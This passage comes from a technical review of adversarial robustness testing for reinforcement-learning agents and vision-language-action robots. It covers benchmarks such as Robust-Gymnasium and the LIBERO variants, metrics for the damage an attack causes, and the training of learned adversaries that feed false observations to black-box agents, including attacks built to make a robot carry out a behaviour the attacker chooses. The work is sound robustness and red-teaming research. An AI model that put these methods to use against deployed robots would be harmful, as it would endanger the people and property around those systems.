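- External disturbance alters the surroundings, for example with wind or a second arm that gets in the way.

The first two work with every disruptor, and the other two only with the environment disruptor. The user also chooses how often the disturbance occurs and whether it is present during training or only afterwards. A test of a fixed agent should introduce the disturbance only after training.

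Many of the experiments by Gu and colleagues disturb the agent during training, so they compare learning algorithms rather than finished agents. In one experiment on the simulated walker, the PCRPO algorithm did better with disturbances than without them. The results closest to an attack on a fixed agent come from HalfCheetah, a running robot. Gu and colleagues added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to its observations or actions. Performance fell as the noise grew, and it fell faster when the agent had trained without noise.

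Gu and colleagues use a large language model as the adversary. Their published prompt contains the current and previous reward, the agent's observation as a list of numbers, and a permitted range for the noise. It instructs the model to disturb the observation if the reward has risen, and to return only the revised numbers. The model attacked a simulated ant every 100 or every 500 steps, with noise between 0.2 and 0.8. These attacks reduced the ant's return more than uniform random noise from the same range did, and the more frequent attacks did more harm. They plot these returns but do not tabulate them.

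This adversary is probably far from a worst case. The prompt does not include the agent's actions or the effects of earlier changes, so the model cannot learn which changes work. Its instructions are to make slight revisions that will improve the learning algorithm's robustness, not to make the ant fall. It attacks every 100 steps, at most ten times in a 1000-step episode, and the timing is fixed in advance. Shi and colleagues' learned adversary, by contrast, could react to the robot's posture at every step.

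Uniform noise is also a weak baseline. Noise between 0.2 and 0.8 always raises a reading, by 0.5 on average. For a joint angle in radians, that is about 29 degrees, nearly ten times the orientation error that Shi and colleagues allowed. The comparison between the noise and the language model may also be uneven, because the published code passes the model's answer straight to the agent with no visible check that it stayed within the range.

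The interface is more useful than the adversary that comes with it, because a tester can keep the tasks and replace the adversary with any algorithm, including a stronger attack.

### LIBERO

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows a written instruction, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Researchers usually run four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with 50 fixed starting arrangements per task. A program checks whether the robot has completed the task. LIBERO has no built-in safety measure, though *SABER* (2026), a study of attacks on instructions, adds its own count of constraint violations.

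Many released agents have high clean scores on LIBERO. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven public models that succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed episodes. However, these agents need much more compute than simple control policies. Most VLAs have billions of parameters, while a walker policy with two layers of 64 units, the size Gu and colleagues used, has about 5,700.

The number of actions a VLA carries out between observations also affects an attack test. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) varied this number for several VLAs. One of them, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, carries out 50 actions per observation by default, or 2.5 seconds of movement. It succeeded in 85.7% of standard LIBERO-Object episodes with that setting and in 98.2% with ten actions per observation. In a 220-step episode, an attacker with access to the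 camera could falsify five observations with the default setting and 22 with the shorter one. Testers should therefore fix this number before comparing attacks.

High scores on LIBERO can come from memorised movements. Ide and colleagues found that the target object is in the same place in all 50 starting arrangements for 6 of the 10 LIBERO-Object tasks. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the target in *LIBERO-PRO*, the robot still reached for the target's usual place. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements.

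A robot that takes language instructions may seem robust to attacks on them because it can tell from the scene which task to do. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model called OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. LIBERO-Goal is a better choice for attacks on language because its ten tasks share one scene, which leaves fewer visual hints about the task. A useful check, which Ide and colleagues ran on LIBERO-Goal, is to give the robot the instruction for a different task and record which of the two it completes.

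### Natural variation and attacks

Several variants of LIBERO change the camera angle, layout or wording but include no attacker. Their designers choose the changes in advance, and the result is an average over them. The table gives the main figures. *LIBERO-Para*'s results come from a comparison in *CoBoVLA* (2026), and its size comes from *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

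| Variant | What changes | Size | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Layout, camera, robot's starting pose, wording, light, background, image noise | 10,030 task variants | π0, an earlier model than π0.5: 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera, and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose |
| LIBERO-PRO | Objects, positions, wording, task, surroundings | 50 episodes per task | Over 90% to 0% in the worst cases; π0.5 kept 38% on LIBERO-Goal with moved objects |
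| LIBERO-Para | Wording only | 4,092 reworded instructions | 98–99% to 46–76% for four models |
| LIBERO-MOR | Vision, language, joint and gripper readings, actions, surroundings | 13,200 disturbed episodes per model | 79–97% to 40–63% for seven models |

Models have improved on LIBERO-Plus since its release. Fei and colleagues reported 69.6% for the best model without extra training on varied scenes, while *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%. The newer model still scored only 60.9% with changed camera views and 58.4% with changed layouts.

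Such an average can hide a very bad worst case. Suppose a model succeeds in 87.8% of variants of every task, and an attacker can rearrange the scene and see whether the model succeeds. If failures are independent, ten random variants of a task include at least one failure 73% of the time, and twenty do so 93% of the time. The attacker then keeps a variant that caused a failure. This search requires only a record of success or failure, without access to the model's parameters, actions or rewards, so LIBERO-Plus can double as a list of candidate attacks. The tester should rerun the chosen variant several times, because a single failure may be due to chance.

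Robustness to small attacks does not imply robustness to natural changes. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera up to twice its original distance from the scene, which changes pixel values by far more than 8 brightness levels. Performance also depends on how strong the change is. When Chen and colleagues applied motion blur at three levels, π0.5 kept 67% of its clean success rate at the mildest level, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest.

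Changes to the scene can also make a task impossible, in which case failure is not evidence of a weakness in the robot. To rule out such cases, Ide and colleagues moved target objects by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the 27 of 50 placements where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. On those 27 placements, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of episodes and another VLA, X-VLA, in 22.1%, though both had scored about 98% on the standard arrangements. Testers can use the same filter for scene attacks.

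Test suites reword instructions in different ways, so the choice of suite needs particular care. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) notes that LIBERO-PRO swaps one verb for another, such as "grab" for "pick up", while LIBERO-Plus may describe a plate as a flat surface for holding food. Suites can also rank models differently. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para.

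LIBERO-Plus contains something like an accidental attack on the instruction. Ide and colleagues found that 8,493 of its variants add settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to the text the robot receives. This equals the number of variants outside the language category, which has 1,537 according to *DIVA* (2026). Removing the extra text raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA, a small open model, by 18 to 52 percentage points, depending on the version and suite. The success rates of eight other models changed by at most 8.2 points. Anyone using these variants to test attacks on the camera or the scene should remove the extra text first, or the results will mix the effects of the attack with those of the altered instruction.

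### Matching threat models to environments

| What the attacker changes or wants | Environment | Damage it can record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint readings | MuJoCo locomotion | Return, falls | No images or instructions |
| Camera images | MuJoCo or DeepMind Control tasks from pixels | Return | Bare scenes |
| A chosen wrong behaviour | Meta-World | Success at the original and the opposite task | No safety cost |
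| Rule violations | Bullet-Safety-Gym, MetaDrive, Safety MuJoCo | Safety cost, return | No instructions |
| Motor commands, physics or another robot | Robust-Gymnasium | Return | Weak built-in adversary |
| Written instruction | LIBERO-Goal | Task success | Some models may ignore the text |
| Objects, viewpoint or light | LIBERO with LIBERO-Plus variants | Task success | No search for the worst variant |

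None of these suites sets a standard level of access and a query limit for the attacker. RoAd-RL includes only gradient attacks and leaves black-box ones to future work, and *ARB4WM* is white-box throughout. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three VLAs across the four LIBERO suites but ran each attack with its original settings, so its ranking does not show which attack would do the most damage if all the attackers had equal access.

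Researchers who study attacks with limited access set their own limits. *SABER* allows 200 character edits and four rounds of tool use per episode, and tests its attacker on tasks the attacker was not trained on. *AdvNav* (2026), which attacks agents that navigate simulated buildings by following instructions, gives its attack and the comparison methods the same query budget. Test environments also vary. A table in the survey by Li and colleagues, *Safety in Embodied AI*, lists nine black-box attacks on visual perception, and the driving simulator CARLA is the only test environment used for more than one of these attacks.

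Until a standard exists, a tester can apply the limits from a published attack, such as SEBA's numbers of environment steps and queries, to every attack in the comparison. For VLAs, steps and queries should have separate limits. A model that carries out ten actions per query needs only 22 queries for a 220-step episode, so a query limit copied from a walker that is queried at every step would allow ten times as many episodes.

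## Measuring the damage: return, success, safety and cost to the attacker

Testers run episodes with and without the attack. For each episode they record the return and length, and sometimes whether the agent succeeded and how many rule violations occurred. They can calculate damage from these records in several ways, and the choice can change which of two agents looks more robust.

### Measures based on return

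Let R₀ be the agent's mean return without an attack and R₁ its mean return under attack. Let F be a floor, the mean return of a policy with no skill, such as one that picks actions at random. The table applies five measures to results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The results are old and serve only as a worked example.

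All three agents learned with versions of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. SA-PPO adds a penalty for actions that change sharply when the readings change slightly. ATLA-PPO trains the agent against a learned adversary, and the version shown here also has a memory (an LSTM network) and a similar penalty.

| Measure | Formula | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean return | R₀ | 7117 | 3632 | 6157 |
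| Attacked return | R₁ | −660 | 3028 | 4806 |
| Absolute drop | R₀ − R₁ | 7777 | 604 | 1351 |
| Relative drop | (R₀ − R₁) / R₀ | 109% | 17% | 22% |
| Rescaled drop, with F = −280 | (R₀ − R₁) / (R₀ − F) | 105% | 15% | 21% |

SA-PPO has the smallest drop by all three drop measures, but ATLA-PPO has the highest attacked return. For someone who needs the robot to run, ATLA-PPO is clearly better, because it earned more under attack than SA-PPO earned without one. A drop only compares an agent's performance under attack with its own clean performance. A robot that never moves has almost no return to lose, so its drop would be close to zero. A tester who reports a drop should always give the clean return with it.

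### Why a floor is needed

Plain PPO lost 109% of its return because the attack made the robot run backwards, which earns negative reward. The figure looks odd because a return of zero has no special meaning in most tasks. If HalfCheetah gave 1 extra point per step, every return would rise by 1000, since its episodes always last 1000 steps. PPO's relative drop would then fall from 109% to 96%, although the robot behaved exactly as before. The rescaled drop would stay at 105%, because its floor, the return of an agent acting at random, would also rise by 1000. The 105% means that the attacked agent did worse than the random one.

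Relative measures fail badly when the clean return is close to zero. Mohan and colleagues divide attacked performance by clean performance. With a defence that clips unusual readings, this ratio was about −16 for their weakest moon-landing agent and about −0.5 for a stronger one. If the weak agent's clean return was 10 and the defence cut it to −160, the ratio would be −16, although a drop of 170 points is modest in a task where a random policy's return can be around −214. Measured from −214, the agent would keep 54 of its 224 points, or 24%.

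To compare agents with each other, a tester can use one scale for all of them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, use

S = 100 · (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min and R_max are fixed for each task. For HalfCheetah they are −280, from a random policy, and 12,135, from an expert one. On this scale, ATLA-PPO falls from 52 to 41, SA-PPO from 32 to 27, and plain PPO from 60 to −3. Chen and colleagues do not round negative scores up to zero, which would hide the fact that an agent did worse than chance.

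Published reference values differ, so testers have to state which ones they used. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives HalfCheetah a floor of −289 and a ceiling of 10,574. Its floor is almost the same, but its lower ceiling would raise ATLA-PPO's score under attack from 41 to 47.

The floor can also be the return of a policy trained with its observations masked out, a widely used choice for one set of video games. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) measured random policies on the same scale, and most scored below zero. In CoinRun, the published floor is 5 and the ceiling is 10, while the random policy earned about 3.3 on unfamiliar levels. An agent with a return of 5 would score 0 with the published floor and about 0.25 with the random policy's return as the floor.

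For attacks on observations, a masked-out policy is arguably a better floor than a random one. Its return is what an agent can earn without its sensors, so if an attacked agent earns less, the false readings did more harm than having no readings. A masked-out policy requires an extra training run, whereas a random policy takes almost no compute.

### The lowest return over several attacks

An attacker can try several methods and keep the best one, so a tester should do the same. If R̄ₖ is the agent's mean return under attack k, the measure is

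R_worst = min over k of R̄ₖ.

Each attacked return in the table is a minimum of this kind, taken over hundreds of adversaries from six types of attack. Random noise cut plain PPO's return on HalfCheetah by 23%, to 5486, so a tester who had tried nothing else would have called this agent fairly robust. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, cut the unattacked return by 93%, to 489, and the robot more or less stopped moving. Only the learned adversary made it run backwards.

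The formula averages each method's return over episodes, then picks the lowest mean, which describes an attacker who chooses one method and keeps to it. Taking the lowest return for each starting position before averaging describes an attacker who knows which method works best from each position. The second figure can never be higher than the first. In either case, the winning attack needs to be rerun on fresh episodes.

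R_worst is still a mean over episodes, and a mean can hide disasters. If a walker reaches a return of 4000 in half of its attacked episodes and falls early in the other half with 800, its mean is 2400, which describes none of the episodes. Mohan and colleagues include a measure for this in their library, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the mean return of the worst share α of episodes:

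CVaR_α = mean of the lowest α·N returns out of N.

With α = 10%, the walker's CVaR is 800. The measure needs plenty of episodes, because 10% of 50 episodes is only five.

### Return as the budget grows

All these figures belong to one perturbation budget. Testing several budgets, from ε₀ = 0 up to ε_K, gives a curve of return against ε, which *ARB4WM* condenses into the area under it:

AUC = Σ ½ · [R(εₖ) + R(εₖ₊₁)] · (εₖ₊₁ − εₖ), summed over k from 0 to K − 1.

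Dividing by ε_K − ε₀ turns the area into an average return. Suppose a walker's return is 4000 with no attack, 3600 at ε = 0.05, 1200 at 0.1 and 800 at 0.2. The three strips have areas of 190, 120 and 100, which add up to 410. Dividing by 0.2 gives an average of 2050. If the tester had stopped at ε = 0.1, the average would have been 3100. Two areas are therefore comparable only if they cover the same budgets.

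The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A slow walker with a return of 2050 at every budget has the same area as the walker above, which earns almost twice that return until the attack gets strong and then collapses. If the tester divides each area by the agent's own clean return, as Mohan and colleagues do, the slow walker scores 1.00 and the fast one 0.51. This is the same reversal as with SA-PPO and ATLA-PPO. Publishing the whole curve avoids the problem.

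*ARB4WM* instead divides by a constant, 1000 for the DeepMind Control tasks and 1 for success rates in Meta-World. Although the paper calls the result "clean-normalized", an agent with a lower clean return still gets a lower score. One of its agents, Dreamer-Pro, had a clean return of 859 on the control tasks, so it could not have scored much above 0.86 even if no attack had affected it.

Averaging over attacks can also make an agent look more robust than it is in the worst case. The most robust agent in *ARB4WM*, R2-Dreamer, has an average score of 0.452 on the control tasks across five optimised attacks and random noise. Without the noise, the average would be 0.379, and under the most damaging attack the score is 0.350. An attacker would choose that attack, so 0.350 is the best of the three estimates of the worst case.

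### When return hides unsafe behaviour

Return can stay high while an agent becomes dangerous. Fan and colleagues attacked a simulated car in MetaDrive whose safety cost is the number of steps on which it exceeds 10 kilometres per hour. Without an attack, its return was 256.5 and its safety cost was 0.01 per episode. At the two smaller attack budgets, return was still about 255. At the largest, return fell 4% to 246.7, while the safety cost rose to 11.93, or about 12 steps of speeding in an episode of up to 1001 steps. That is more than a thousand times the clean figure, but when the clean cost is nearly zero, testers should report the increase as a count, because a ratio exaggerates it.

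The effect was much stronger on DroneRun, where a simulated drone flies down a corridor under a speed limit. Without an attack, the drone's return was 1137. At the smallest budget, the attack cut it to 829 and caused 8.68 violations per episode. At the largest, the drone committed violations on 256 of at most 300 steps, but its return was 963.9, so return alone would make this attack look milder than the one with the smallest budget. A likely reason is that the task rewards fast movement, so a speeding drone can recover some of the return lost to the attack.

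Total safety cost can mislead too, because an agent that crashes early has no time to break more rules. Fan and colleagues therefore also report a violation rate per step,

rate = Σ Cᵢ / Σ Tᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the number of violations in episode i and Tᵢ is its length in steps. On DroneCircle, where a drone has to fly in a circle without crossing a side boundary, the rate rose from 0.092 at ε = 0.01 to 0.264 at ε = 0.20. Over the same range, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost went up from 27 per episode at ε = 0.01 to 55 at ε = 0.05, then down to 43 at ε = 0.10. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the attack at 0.10 was weaker than the one at 0.05.

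The formula divides total violations by total steps, which is different from averaging the rates of individual episodes. Suppose one episode has 30 violations in 300 steps and another has 10 in 10 steps before a crash. The formula gives 40/310, or 13%, while the average of the two rates is 55%. The first figure gives each step equal weight and the second gives each episode equal weight, so a report should state which one it uses.

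Crashes also need their own measure. In the MetaDrive test, leaving the road or hitting something ends the episode but adds nothing to the safety cost, so a car that drove straight off the road at low speed would have a safety cost of zero.

Chen and colleagues measure performance and safety separately in their two hardest simulated tasks. For a humanoid robot, performance is a rescaled return, and safety is the share of episodes in which the robot survives for 20 seconds when its actions arrive late. For an arm that opens a drawer, performance is the share of episodes in which the drawer opens by more than 30 centimetres, and safety is the share in which a running count of joint-limit violations stays below 20. These pass-or-fail measures are easy to read, but they count a robot that narrowly fails the same as one that exceeds the limit tenfold.

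### Task failure and time to failure

For robots that learned from demonstrations, the basic measure is the success rate. Many papers report an "attack success rate", which can mean at least three things. Suppose a robot completes 60% of its tasks without an attack and 30% with one:

- Its failure rate under attack is 70%.
- Its success rate has dropped by 30 percentage points.
- It has lost 50% of its successes.

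The first figure makes weak robots look like victims of strong attacks, since this robot already failed 40% of the time. A fairer measure is the share of successes that the attack turns into failures:

flip rate = (episodes that succeed without the attack and fail with it) / (episodes that succeed without it).

To measure how many successes the attack turns into failures, the tester runs each starting arrangement twice, once with the attack and once without. If the robot's actions or the simulator are partly random, some successes would turn into failures anyway. The tester can count these by repeating the run without the attack.

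Time to failure shows how much warning a supervisor would have. When Fan and colleagues attacked their small wheeled robot on a real track, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, and the median run lasted 93 of the planned 300 steps. Two comparison attacks with the same access forced it off in 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 runs. Most of those runs lasted to the end, so the median for both attacks would be 300 steps, which hides the failures. Averaging only the failed runs would be more misleading, because an attack that caused one very quick failure in 100 runs would look highly damaging. Reports of time to failure should therefore always include the share of runs that failed.

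For the real robot, Fan and colleagues also combine exits and violations in one figure. They add the steps on which the robot broke a limit on speed or turning to the steps it never drove because it had left the track, and divide by 300. The attack raised this figure from 9.0% to 65.2%. If the robot leaves the track at step 93, the undriven steps alone add 69%, so the figure mostly reflects early exits rather than how the robot drove before them. It does solve the problem seen on DroneCircle, where an early crash could lower the total.

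### Success at inducing a chosen behaviour

Some attackers want a particular outcome unrelated to the agent's reward. Yamabe and colleagues describe making a self-driving car detour past a certain shop. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that collects coins. An attack that minimises the robot's return only has to keep it away from the coins, while an attacker who wants to destroy it would steer it into a bomb. Both attacks might reduce the return to zero.

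When the attacker wants to cause a specific behaviour, the measure is the share of episodes in which that behaviour occurs, and the tester has to define it before the test. Bai and colleagues attacked simulated arms from Meta-World and tried to make them move an object to a place the attacker chose. They counted an attack as successful if the object ended within 5 centimetres of that place. In other tests, they tried to make each arm do the opposite of its task and used Meta-World's own tests to judge success.

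Their results show why return is a poor substitute. Two of the comparison attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, were originally designed to minimise return. They were retrained with the true reward for the wrong behaviour, to make an arm open a drawer when it had learned to close it, or the reverse. SA-RL and PA-AD succeeded 81% and 89% of the time on Drawer Close, but only about 1% and 2% of the time on Drawer Open. *RAT* reached 92% on Drawer Close and 86% on Drawer Open. An average over tasks would hide such differences, so each behaviour needs its own figure.

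A success rate also needs a baseline, because the chosen behaviour might occur without an attack. Random noise produced the opposite behaviour in 5.5% of episodes on one window task and in 1% or fewer on the other seven tasks. Huang and colleagues tested a narrower goal, pushing one of an agent's motor commands into a chosen range. On a walking task, SEBA kept the command within the range on 91.3% of steps, against 37.2% for projected gradient descent. Their comparison has no unattacked agent, so it does not show how often the command would have been in that range without an attack. Controlling one motor command is also much less than controlling where a robot goes.

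### What the attack cost

A damage figure means little without a measure of the resources the attacker used to produce it. Huang and colleagues count the environment steps and agent queries used to train the attacker, and the queries per step during the attack. The table gives these counts with the return on their walking task, where the return without an attack was 944.

| Attack | Access | Attacked return | Environment steps in training | Queries in training | Queries per attacked step |
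|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | White-box | 343 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| MAD, which moves the action as far as possible | White-box | 150 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Square, a random search | Black-box | 752 | 0 | 0 | 202 |
| SimBA | Black-box | 69 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Learned adversary | Black-box | 631 | 4 million | 4 million | 0 |
| SEBA | Black-box | 36 | 160,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| SEBA without its world model | Black-box | 36 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |

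The last two rows show why steps and queries need separate columns. SEBA's world model cuts environment steps to a fifth but doesn't reduce the number of queries. It therefore helps an attacker who can run the agent on any image but has little time with the real robot, and doesn't help one whose main limit is the number of queries.

Attacks that train beforehand and attacks that search at every step become comparable once the tester fixes the length of the test:

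total queries = queries in training + (queries per attacked step × number of attacked steps).

SimBA needs no training but uses 400 queries per step, so it uses fewer queries than SEBA in tests of under 2000 attacked steps and more in longer ones. Query counts don't measure speed, however, and SimBA is probably too slow to attack a robot that has to act in real time.

Reports often omit three other parts of the attacker's effort. The first is failed attempts. When a tester reports the lowest return over hundreds of adversaries, the reported effort should include training all of them. If a tester trains 100 adversaries for 2 million steps each, the total is 200 million steps, not just the 2 million used to train the most damaging one.

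Attacks also take data and human effort. Fan and colleagues' attack needs 20 recorded episodes, plus 25 gradient calculations on the attacker's own models at every control step. *RAT* learns the behaviour the attacker wants from 1000 to 9000 judgements per task, each about which of two short clips is closer to that behaviour. In the experiments, an error-free script supplied these judgements, but real people would make mistakes.

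The last measure is the share of steps attacked. On four control tasks in *ARB4WM*, R2-Dreamer's average score was 0.58 when the attacker changed every frame, 0.77 when it changed every second frame and 0.94 when it changed every fourth. Timing also mattered. Changing only the first half of an episode gave a score of 0.75, and changing only the second half gave 0.81, although both altered the same number of frames.

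### Which measures to report

The table gives a main measure for each goal. The other entries in each row guard against the errors described above.

| Attacker's goal | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | Lowest mean return over all attacks tried | Clean return, floor, curve against ε, mean of the worst 10% of episodes |
| Task failure | Success rate with and without the attack | Share of clean successes that become failures |
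| Broken safety rules | Violations per episode and per step | Share of episodes that end early, return |
| A fall or crash | Share of episodes with a fall or crash | Median time to failure, counting runs that never fail |
| A chosen behaviour | Share of episodes in which it occurs | The same share without an attack and with random noise |

Every row should also include the cost to the attacker and the range of outcomes across episodes, with confidence intervals. If there is space for only two numbers, they should be the main measure's raw values with and without the attack, because readers can calculate any drop from these values but can't recover them from a percentage alone.

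## Training an adversary against an agent that can be run but not opened

An outside evaluator can often run an agent on any observation and watch what happens next, without access to its parameters. That is enough to train an adversary, a second policy that learns by trial and error which false observations reduce the agent's reward the most. At each step, the adversary needs the true observation, a way to overwrite it, and the agent's reward. It doesn't need gradients or access to the agent's actions.

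### The agent as part of the environment

The method is based on the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2020. It is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a set B(s) of false observations that the attacker may show the agent in state s.

Suppose the agent has finished learning, so that its policy π is a fixed rule. One step of the attacked system then goes as follows:

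1. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a false observation s̃.
2. The agent takes action a with probability π(a | s̃).
3. The world moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r.

The attacker makes a choice only in step 1. Steps 2 and 3 follow fixed probabilities, so the attacker can treat the agent and the world as a single system with one transition rule:

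p̂(s′ | s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a | s̃) · p(s′ | s, a).

Training the adversary is a new Markov decision process in which the attacker's actions are false observations and its reward is −r, the negative of the agent's reward.

A large penalty for any observation outside B(s) keeps the attacker within the budget. Suppose the agent's reward is always between 0 and 5 per step and γ is 0.99. An attacker that stays within the budget then loses at most 5 per step, a discounted total of 500, so if the penalty is larger than 500, breaking the budget even once is never worthwhile. In practice, the program clips each change to the permitted range instead.

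An ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy under mild conditions, and in this one the optimal policy is the worst attack within the budget. To prove this, Zhang and colleagues write the agent's expected return under attack as a recursion, and do the same for the attacker's. The two recursions differ only in sign. The attacker's expected return is therefore exactly minus the agent's from every state, and maximising one minimises the other. Under the worst attack, the agent's expected return V satisfies

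V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The attacker picks the false observation that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, assuming the attack continues.

It also follows that the most damaging attack needs neither randomness nor memory, because the most harmful false observation depends only on the current true state. This holds only if the agent has no memory. If it does, its memory becomes part of the state, so Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary a memory too when they attacked such agents in 2021. If the agent keeps learning during the attack, the argument fails because the transition rule keeps changing.

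### A gridworld without a neural network

The 2021 paper illustrates the result with a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Reaching the target earns 1 point and ends the game, and each visit to a trap costs 1 point. The attacker can report the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring cells.

The agent's policy is a table that lists the best move for each cell. The agent easily reaches the target without an attack, but under the optimal attack it repeatedly walks into a trap and never gets there. For example, the agent may be in a cell where it should move right and there is a trap directly above. If the correct move from the cell on the left is up, the attacker tells the agent it is in that cell, and the agent moves up into the trap.

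Zhang and colleagues give the attacked return as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted sum of an endless series of losses. With their discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted loss could not exceed 10.

Because the policy is a table, the attack doesn't exploit a flaw in a neural network. Each move is correct for the reported cell but wrong for the real one. A smoother network would therefore not solve the problem, but a policy that also used earlier observations almost eliminated the damage from the same attacker.

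### The training loop

In the gridworld, a computer can work out the optimal attack exactly because it can go through every cell. Nobody can list all the states of a walking robot, and the attacker usually doesn't know its transition probabilities. The attacker therefore trains a neural network with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm:

```
start with an untrained adversary network
repeat until the agent's return stops falling:
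    repeat for a few thousand steps:
        s  = true observation
        Δ  = adversary's output for s, with some random variation
        clip every coordinate of Δ to the range −ε to +ε
        run the agent on s + Δ and carry out its action
        record s, Δ, minus the agent's reward, and the next observation
    update the adversary from the recorded steps
```

The random variation lets the adversary discover changes it would not otherwise try. The update makes changes that led to low returns for the agent more likely. Each pass through the inner loop takes one environment step and one query of the agent.

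The proof guarantees only that a worst attack exists. Training may get stuck far from it, and the result depends on settings such as the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each agent, mostly varying the learning rates between about 0.3 and 3 times a reference value, and reported the most damaging one. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the attack.

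A tester can reward the adversary for causing a specific kind of failure, instead of using the agent's reward with the sign reversed. To test for speeding, for example, the tester can reward the adversary for each violation, and the same training loop will search for false observations that cause the agent to speed.

### Results on plain PPO agents

The 2021 experiments tested agents trained with ordinary PPO on four simulated bodies. The attacker could change each reading by up to ε, measured in units that put all readings on a similar scale. Each figure in the table is a mean return over 50 episodes.

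| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2D, ε = 0.05 | Ant, ε = 0.15 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3167 | 4472 | 5687 | 7117 |
| Random noise | 2101 | 3007 | 5261 | 5486 |
| Critic-based | 1464 | 3424 | 4934 | 5761 |
| Action-difference (MAD) | 1410 | 2869 | 1759 | 1836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1336 | 268 | 489 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1086 | −872 | −660 |

The learned adversary did the most damage on all four tasks. Ant and HalfCheetah both moved backwards under its attack. On Hopper, the standard deviation across episodes was only 9 points, which suggests the robot fell at almost the same moment every time.

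The three attacks listed between random noise and the learned adversary all use gradients. The action-difference attack uses the policy's gradients to find the false observation that moves the agent's action as far as possible from the clean one. The critic-based attack uses the gradients of the critic from the agent's training. Robust Sarsa trains its own critic from the agent's behavior, then uses the gradients of that critic and the policy to find the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value.

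The table shows the best of 30 critics for Robust Sarsa but the best of 100 to 200 learned adversaries, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gap on Hopper and Walker2D. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the gap is more than 1100 points, which is probably too large for extra attempts to explain.

The table also describes only one agent per task. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 for each task and chose the one with median robustness. Agents trained in the same way can differ greatly in robustness. In the group's 2020 experiments, which used the same training settings and the same ε as in 2021, the action-difference attack reduced a walker's return only from 4619 to 4469.

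### Why the largest change in action does less harm

The action-difference attack has no information about which actions are harmful. Suppose the clean observation produces a torque of 0.2, and the attacker can push it anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5. The attack chooses −0.3 because that is furthest from 0.2. If −0.3 only slows the leg while 0.5 makes the robot trip, the attack has picked the less harmful action.

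A critic can help with this only if it estimates the right quantity. On Walker2D and HalfCheetah, the critic-based attack did less damage than random noise, probably for a reason Zhang and colleagues had already given in 2020. PPO's critic estimates the value of being in a given state, so the attack searches for a false observation that shows the agent in a low-value state. The agent may respond to that observation harmlessly. For example, a walker shown a slight forward tilt may lean back a little and keep walking.

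Robust Sarsa avoids this error because its critic estimates the return if the agent takes a given action in the true state and then behaves normally. However, this means that the attack picks the worst single action at each step as if no further attack would follow, without planning how successive actions will combine.

The learned adversary trains on returns that include the effects of its own later interference, so it can take a step that does no immediate harm to the agent but makes a later fall possible. This probably explains the difference on HalfCheetah, where single bad actions are enough to stop the robot but making it run backwards takes a coordinated series of movements.

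### PA-AD

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that choose each step separately "myopic". They prove that such attacks can miss the worst case. Their own attack, PA-AD, plans ahead like the learned adversary but splits the work between two parts:

- A director, trained by reinforcement learning, decides which action the agent should be pushed towards.
- An actor, which needs no training, uses the policy's gradients to find the false observation that brings the agent closest to that action.

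This makes the learning problem smaller. The director chooses 6 torques for the walker instead of changes to 17 readings, and 8 numbers for Ant instead of 111. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director still produces a worst-case attack within the budget.

They tested PA-AD on the same plain PPO agents with the same budgets. It reduced Hopper's return to 160, Walker2D's to 804 and Ant's to −2580. On HalfCheetah it reached only −356, so the learned adversary remained stronger there. In theory both methods have the same optimum, so these differences reflect how far training fell short of it. On Ant, the learned adversary from 2021 left the return at least 1700 points above the lowest an attack could reach.

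PA-AD is white-box because its actor needs the policy's gradients, so an evaluator with limited access can't run it directly. Its results still show that a learned adversary may be far from the worst case.

### Larger and newer tests

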